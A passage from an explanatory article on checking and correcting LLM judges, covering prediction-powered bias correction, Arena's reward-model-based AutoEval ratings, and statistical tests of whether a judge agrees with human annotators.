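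If people label a random sample of the chatbot's answers, the judge's bias cancels for any value of $\lambda$, because it affects both of the judge's averages equally. Any bias towards the chatbot's style cancels too. The correction applies only to the chatbot whose answers people labelled, so a developer comparing two chatbots needs labels for both.

The correction is also of little use for single answers. The 1.5 points are an average of errors that might range from minus 2 to plus 5, so most grades would still be wrong after subtracting 1.5.

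How many labels the judge saves depends on how well its grades predict the human ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the factor by which the judge increases the value of each human label:

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2\,(1-n/N)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's grades and people's, $n$ is the number of labelled answers and $N$ is the number that the judge graded. In the example, if $\rho^2$ is 0.4, the factor is 1.6, so the 50 labels are as informative as about 80 without the judge. As $N$ grows without limit, the formula approaches the bound that Dorner and colleagues derived. Arawjo recommends the method when $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4 and advises against using the judge when it is below 0.2, where the factor can't exceed 1.25. Many judges fall short of 0.4, since a correlation of 0.5 gives a $\rho^2$ of only 0.25.

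Divekar and Majumder (2026), in *PRECISE*, tested the method on Amazon product searches by estimating the share of the first four results that were relevant. The true share was 89.7%. With 30 labelled searches, the standard error was 4.45 percentage points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments of 3,000 other searches reduced it to 3.67, about the same as labelling 44 searches by hand. With 60,000 judgments, it was 4.45 again, which the theory doesn't predict and which may be noise. They then used 100 labelled searches and 8,400 unlabelled ones to choose among three versions of the search system in an Indian shopping app. A live test with customers confirmed their choice.

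In other cases the judge's scores barely help. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, where the judges predicted the workers' ratings poorly, even the best weight could reduce the standard error by only 4.3%, and the typical reduction in practice was zero. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found a related problem when comparing versions of AI agents that write software. Two versions of an agent succeed or fail together on many tasks, so the comparison depends on the tasks where only one succeeds. The judges were worse at telling success from failure on those tasks. Their errors also changed from one agent to another, so labels collected for an old version can't safely correct the scores of a new one.

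### Training on human choices

The methods so far don't change the judge's preferences. Developers can change them by training a model on human choices. This needs far more labels, but a small trained model can do better than large prompted ones, as Qwen3-8B did in *LLMAdBench*. The majority vote it beat matched only about half of the human verdicts, while random guessing among A, B and a tie would match a third.

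Arena has far more human choices than most developers. Its AutoEval system, announced in July 2026, uses a reward model trained on millions of its visitors' votes to rate new models before enough people have voted on them. Arena describes four steps:

1. Take real prompts and answers from Arena battles.
2. Have the new model answer the same prompts.
3. Score each answer separately with the reward model, and convert the difference between the two scores into a vote.
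4. Combine these votes with human votes for the other models, and calculate ratings with the usual Arena method.

The votes in the third step are "soft", meaning that they can be fractions. If the two answers score $s_A$ and $s_B$, answer A's share of the vote is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

If answer A scores 1.9 and answer B scores 1.5, A gets 0.6 of a vote and B gets 0.4. The split follows the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model, applied to two answers instead of two chatbots. A narrow preference therefore counts for less than a clear one, whereas a printed verdict would give A the full vote in both cases.

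To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and had it rate models released later. Its ratings had a rank correlation above 0.98 with those from later human votes. Across more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when their ratings differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15.

A 10-point lead is very small, corresponding to winning only 51.4% of battles. For pairs of models less than 50 points apart, the MT-Bench order in June 2023 matched the voters' order only about two thirds of the time. This accuracy on close pairs is more informative than the 0.98 figure, which could be high because the models varied widely in strength.

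Arena is reporting on its own product, and its announcement doesn't list the models or give the number of votes behind each rating. AutoEval's success also can't all be due to the reward model, because AutoEval has advantages over a benchmark like MT-Bench. It uses prompts from the same visitors whose votes it is meant to predict, and human votes still determine how strong the opponents are.

Arena also says that the reward model predicts individual human choices 8 to 10% more accurately than Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 do when prompted as judges. It doesn't give the accuracy of the reward model or the judges, or say whether the difference is in percentage points. The improvement on single choices is modest compared with the precision of the ratings, which average many soft votes.

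The reward model scores each answer separately, yet its scores can apparently rank models that are very close. Scoring one answer at a time therefore doesn't explain why MT-Bench grades are weak. More likely causes are that the grades are whole numbers, which often tie, and that nobody fitted their scale to human choices.

But the reward model's scores aren't calibrated grades either. Adding 3 points to both answers' scores leaves the predicted vote unchanged, so training on winners and losers doesn't determine what a score of 1.9 means. Two bad answers to one prompt could both score higher than two good answers to another. Arena notes that a tie can mean two good answers or two bad ones and says it models ties explicitly, which might add some information about absolute quality. To set a pass mark, a developer would still have to compare the scores with human grades.

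Training on votes also teaches a model the voters' mistakes, such as overlooking factual errors. Arena writes that the reward model needs continual training on recent votes as well as old ones, because visitors' expectations change and the differences between models become subtler.

### Checking a judge before use

A developer who wants to check a judge against human labels first has to decide whose labels to use. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two groups that had graded the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' grades but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowd workers, and a judge 64 times as large didn't close the gap. The crowd workers' average grades were reliable, so carelessness doesn't explain the difference. The experts predicted the crowd's grades no better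 than the judge did, so the two groups apparently had different ideas of a good summary.

The next step is to decide how much agreement is enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares the judge with the people it would replace. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test then leaves out one person at a time and measures, on each item, how well that person and the judge each agree with the remaining people.

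Suppose three people vote A, A and B, and the judge votes A. When the test leaves out the third person, the judge agrees with both remaining people and the third person agrees with neither, so the judge does better. When it leaves out either of the first two, the judge and that person each agree with one remaining vote, so they tie. For each person left out, a statistical test over all the items then checks whether the judge does at least as well as that person, with a small allowance because a judge is cheaper. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people.

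Calderon and colleagues applied this test to six models on ten datasets, using four prompting methods. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one of the methods. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did better than the open models.

The test needs enough labels from each person. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 people rate 10 pairs each, far too few to tell whether the judge matched any one of them. Arena's votes are even less suitable, because each battle has a single voter.

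*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a newer version from some of the same researchers, removes the requirement that the same people label everything. For each item, it draws three human labels at random and makes a second panel by replacing one of them with the judge's label. It then measures the agreement within each panel, corrected for chance, and repeats this on many random resamples of the items. By default, the judge passes if the mixed panel's disagreement is at most 10% greater than the human panel's in at least 95% of the resamples. For example, if the human panel's agreement is 0.50, the mixed panel's must be more than 0.45.

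About 100 items are often enough for the test, which means at least 300 human labels. Omar and colleagues advise against the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because there is then too little consensus for a judge to match. They ran it on 201 combinations of judge and dataset, with 18 models and 20 datasets. The judge passed in 35% of them with the default prompt and in 47% when each judge used its best prompt. The second figure may be somewhat too high, because trying several prompts gives a poor judge more chances to pass by luck. Results depended mainly on the dataset, so a judge that passed on one task may fail on another.

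Both tests treat the judge and people alike. Many simpler comparisons measure the judge against the median of several people's grades but measure people against one another. A median is steadier than any one person's grade and so easier to match. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) therefore also treats the judge as one more rater and compares it with each person separately.

Even very high agreement doesn't make a judge's raw scores safe for comparing two systems. In Arawjo's simulations, standard statistical tests on raw grades were most likely to produce false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range often called "almost perfect". The risk returned to normal only above 0.99. A likely reason is that a judge with high agreement makes few random errors, so even a slight preference for one system's style becomes statistically significant. With a prediction-powered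 correction, the false positive rate stayed close to the intended 5%, provided the labelled items were a random sample. Arawjo's software gives no results with fewer than 15 human labels. Even a judge that has passed the alternative annotator test needs these labels for each system it compares.
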